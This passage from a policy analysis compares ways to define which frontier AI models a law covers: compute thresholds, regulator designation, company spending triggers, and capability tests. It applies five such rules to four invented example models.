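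On the other hand, very broad authority would let unelected officials decide almost alone which companies to regulate, and it might be unconstitutional. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this requirement leniently, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on that ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect courts to become stricter. A law could give the agency both guidance and room to adapt by naming the capabilities of concern and telling the agency to consider compute, algorithms, data, upstream models and test results.

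The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks, but the threshold is still the original one. California's act requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost minimum. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved, but the cost minimum would still have exempted every cheaper model.

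### Automatic scope or designation

An automatic rule lets a developer find out before training whether a law applies and plan for the cost. The regulator doesn't have to find the model or defend a decision about it. Designation suits a model that simple rules would miss, since officials can weigh its data, any model it was distilled from and its test results together. But officials usually designate a model after training, and they can do so only if they know it exists.

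The United States has already restricted named models. According to a July 2026 column in Business Standard, the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The column called the order impossible to carry out because many of the Anthropic staff working on them are not US citizens. After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, remained available only to selected partners who had accepted strict terms.

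This shows that a government can act on a single model without settling how many operations make it a frontier model. The outcome depended at least partly on safeguards, which Biden's order had treated as irrelevant to the definition. Relying on safeguards makes sense for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, where they stay in place, but not for one that users can download and alter.

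It is also an example of a designation without published criteria. A rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would be next, and no rule required the government to treat the two alike. The column suggests that the administration may have been strong-arming a company it had come to dislike after a dispute over military use of its technology, which nobody outside the government can easily check. The EU's procedure is slower, but its criteria, reassessments and public list make it harder to single out a company for unrelated reasons.

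Bullock and colleagues describe another possibility, based on how the United States regulates chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the country. It treats any chemical not on the list as new, and new chemicals need permission. A similar AI rule would cover models that regulators did not yet understand and stop covering them once they did. This is close to the exemption for models weaker than a known-safe one, and regulators would have the same difficulty deciding when a new model is similar enough to an old one. The law would also need a separate category for models that regulators understood and knew to be dangerous.

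### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base a law's scope on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute instead of research and development.

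They argue that training compute will get harder to define. Large runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the lost compute counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A company may also use a model that is in scope to discover a better architecture, then use that architecture to train a second model with much less compute. Someone would have to decide whether the second model is also in scope. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and a model could then be in scope in one state and not in another.

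A company's spending is much easier to establish, and it changes less from year to year than the design of models. A rule based on spending would cover every model the company makes, including small ones such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals any major new capability in whatever it was training or using.

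Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention theft of an algorithm, sabotage by an employee, and the combination of two models. In their example, a developer has a powerful agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Testing each separately could miss what the two can do together.

They also object to using dangerous capabilities to decide scope, because this would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a serious problem for any capability-based rule that relies on the developer's own tests. A company already in scope because of its spending has much less reason to avoid thorough testing, although finding dangerous capabilities could still bring bad publicity or further duties.

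A company might try to stay under a $1 billion limit by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long treated related firms as one in areas such as banking and labor law, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such splitting would be obvious. A company could also spend $900 million, all of it on rented chips at the price used above, and train five models with 10^26 FLOP each while staying out of scope.

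The more important objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller firms. The distilled student described earlier cost about $1 million to train, so its developer would be far below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this objection. If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier could build such models, a second company-based rule might cover them. If too many firms could, they think strict controls on possessing and using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

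Regulating by company works well for assigning duties such as security, staff vetting and whistleblower protection, but it is a poor way to find small dangerous training runs. A law can combine company-based and compute-based triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would apply to any company that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and would then regulate all of that company's risky activities. California's law combines compute with company size, since its strictest rules apply only above $500 million in revenue. Spending is a better measure than revenue here, because a well-funded company can train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

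### Calls for a federal definition

Two American policy groups called in 2026 for a definition that would change with the technology. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that any statutory definition should be dynamic and, ideally, based on capabilities. He wants a federal law that lets officials designate models in coordination with CAISI, the US government's testing center. Until such a law passes, he wants states to harmonize their rules.

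Sexton accepts compute as a workable proxy for now, but his list of frontier models shows its limits. In May 2026 the list had seven models, including DeepSeek V4. Magic claims to have matched the base version of V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, which implies that V4 Pro's pre-training took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both the American and the European thresholds.

Sexton also cites Epoch AI's projection that 357 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by 2030, and that 239 of those will have passed 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 would then exclude only a third of the models above the European threshold of 10^25. Setting the threshold ten times higher therefore limits the number of models covered for a few years at most.

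The Center for Data Innovation made a similar proposal in August. Congress would direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, consult industry and update the definition regularly. The Center also wants the category to keep covering relatively few models. These aims can conflict if open-weight models reach a dangerous ability a few months after the leading models. The number of models with that ability would then grow quickly, and CAISI would have to leave some of them off the list to keep it short.

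Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim comes first. It would also give a new kind of power to a body that tests models and works with some companies voluntarily. CAISI's choice of benchmarks already has a large effect on which models look strongest. Under this proposal, that choice would also determine who had legal duties, so companies would lobby and sue over it. That pressure is a reason to require CAISI to publish its criteria and explain each change, though it would have to keep some test questions secret. Companies can also lobby over a fixed number of operations, so the pressure is not a strong reason to keep that as the definition.

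### Five rules applied to four models

Four invented models show how the main options differ. The leading model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, can give serious help with a cyberattack. The weak model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its developer chose poor data and it is harmless. The distilled model is the student described earlier, trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and it learned dangerous hacking skills from its teacher. The biological model was trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, entirely on DNA that included human viruses. It could help an expert design a more dangerous virus, though it cannot answer a written question.

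A perfect rule would cover every model except the weak one. The five rules work as follows:

- The fixed rule covers any model above 10^26 FLOP.
- The efficiency-adjusted rule started at 10^26 three years ago and has fallen threefold each year, to 3.7 × 10^24.
- The upstream rule keeps the threshold at 10^26 but adds the compute used to train teachers and generate data. The distilled model's teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the biological model has no teacher.
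- The capability rule covers any model that passes a fixed level on tests of hacking and written tests of biology. Every developer has its finished model tested.
- The last rule presumes that models above 10^26 FLOP are in scope, lets developers rebut this, and allows the regulator to designate any dangerous model, narrow ones included.

| Rule | Leading model | Weak model | Distilled model | Biological model | Errors |
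|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26 | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) | Out (wrong) | 3 |
| Efficiency-adjusted | In | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) | Out (wrong) | 3 |
| Upstream compute counted | In | In (wrong) | In | Out (wrong) | 2 |
| Absolute capability line | In | Out | In | Out (wrong) | 1 |
| Compute filter plus designation | In | In, then out after rebuttal | In if the regulator learns of it | In if the regulator learns of it | 0 to 2 |

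These cases are deliberately hard, so the number of errors does not measure how often each rule would fail in practice. Most models are probably easier to classify.

The fixed rule misclassifies the weak model because it counts training operations and not the resulting capability. It misses the other two because one gained its ability from a teacher model and the other from specialised data.

Adjusting for efficiency does not change which models the rule covers here. The distilled model is still at about a sixth of the lowered threshold, and the biological one at about an eighteenth. With a yearly efficiency gain of 6, the rule would cover the distilled model. With a gain of 16, it would cover both, along with every other model that cost more than about $41,000 to train at the chip price used above. Lowering the threshold cannot exempt the weak model, which the rule already covers.

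The distilled model's ability came from upstream compute, so it makes sense to count that compute and cover the model. But the same rule would also cover a hobbyist's small fine-tuned model, and the EU's narrower way of counting would leave the distilled model out.

The capability rule does best of the automatic ones. It misses the biological model because the tests are written, and a test of how well a model designs viral proteins would correct that if the regulator thought to include one. The count of errors also ignores timing. The leading model comes into scope only after training, too late for the law to require protection against theft during training. The assumption that every developer has its model tested is also generous, because a small company might not know that it had to, or might make little effort.

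A compute filter plus designation brings the leading model into scope before training starts. The weak model's developer has duties until the regulator accepts its test results, but this error is temporary and the cost is modest for a company that could afford a run of that size. The two small models stay out of scope, as they do under the fixed threshold, unless the regulator learns about the teacher or the viral DNA. If developers have to declare these, officials can test both models and designate them. EU law would probably still leave out the biological model, because the Commission can only designate general-purpose models.
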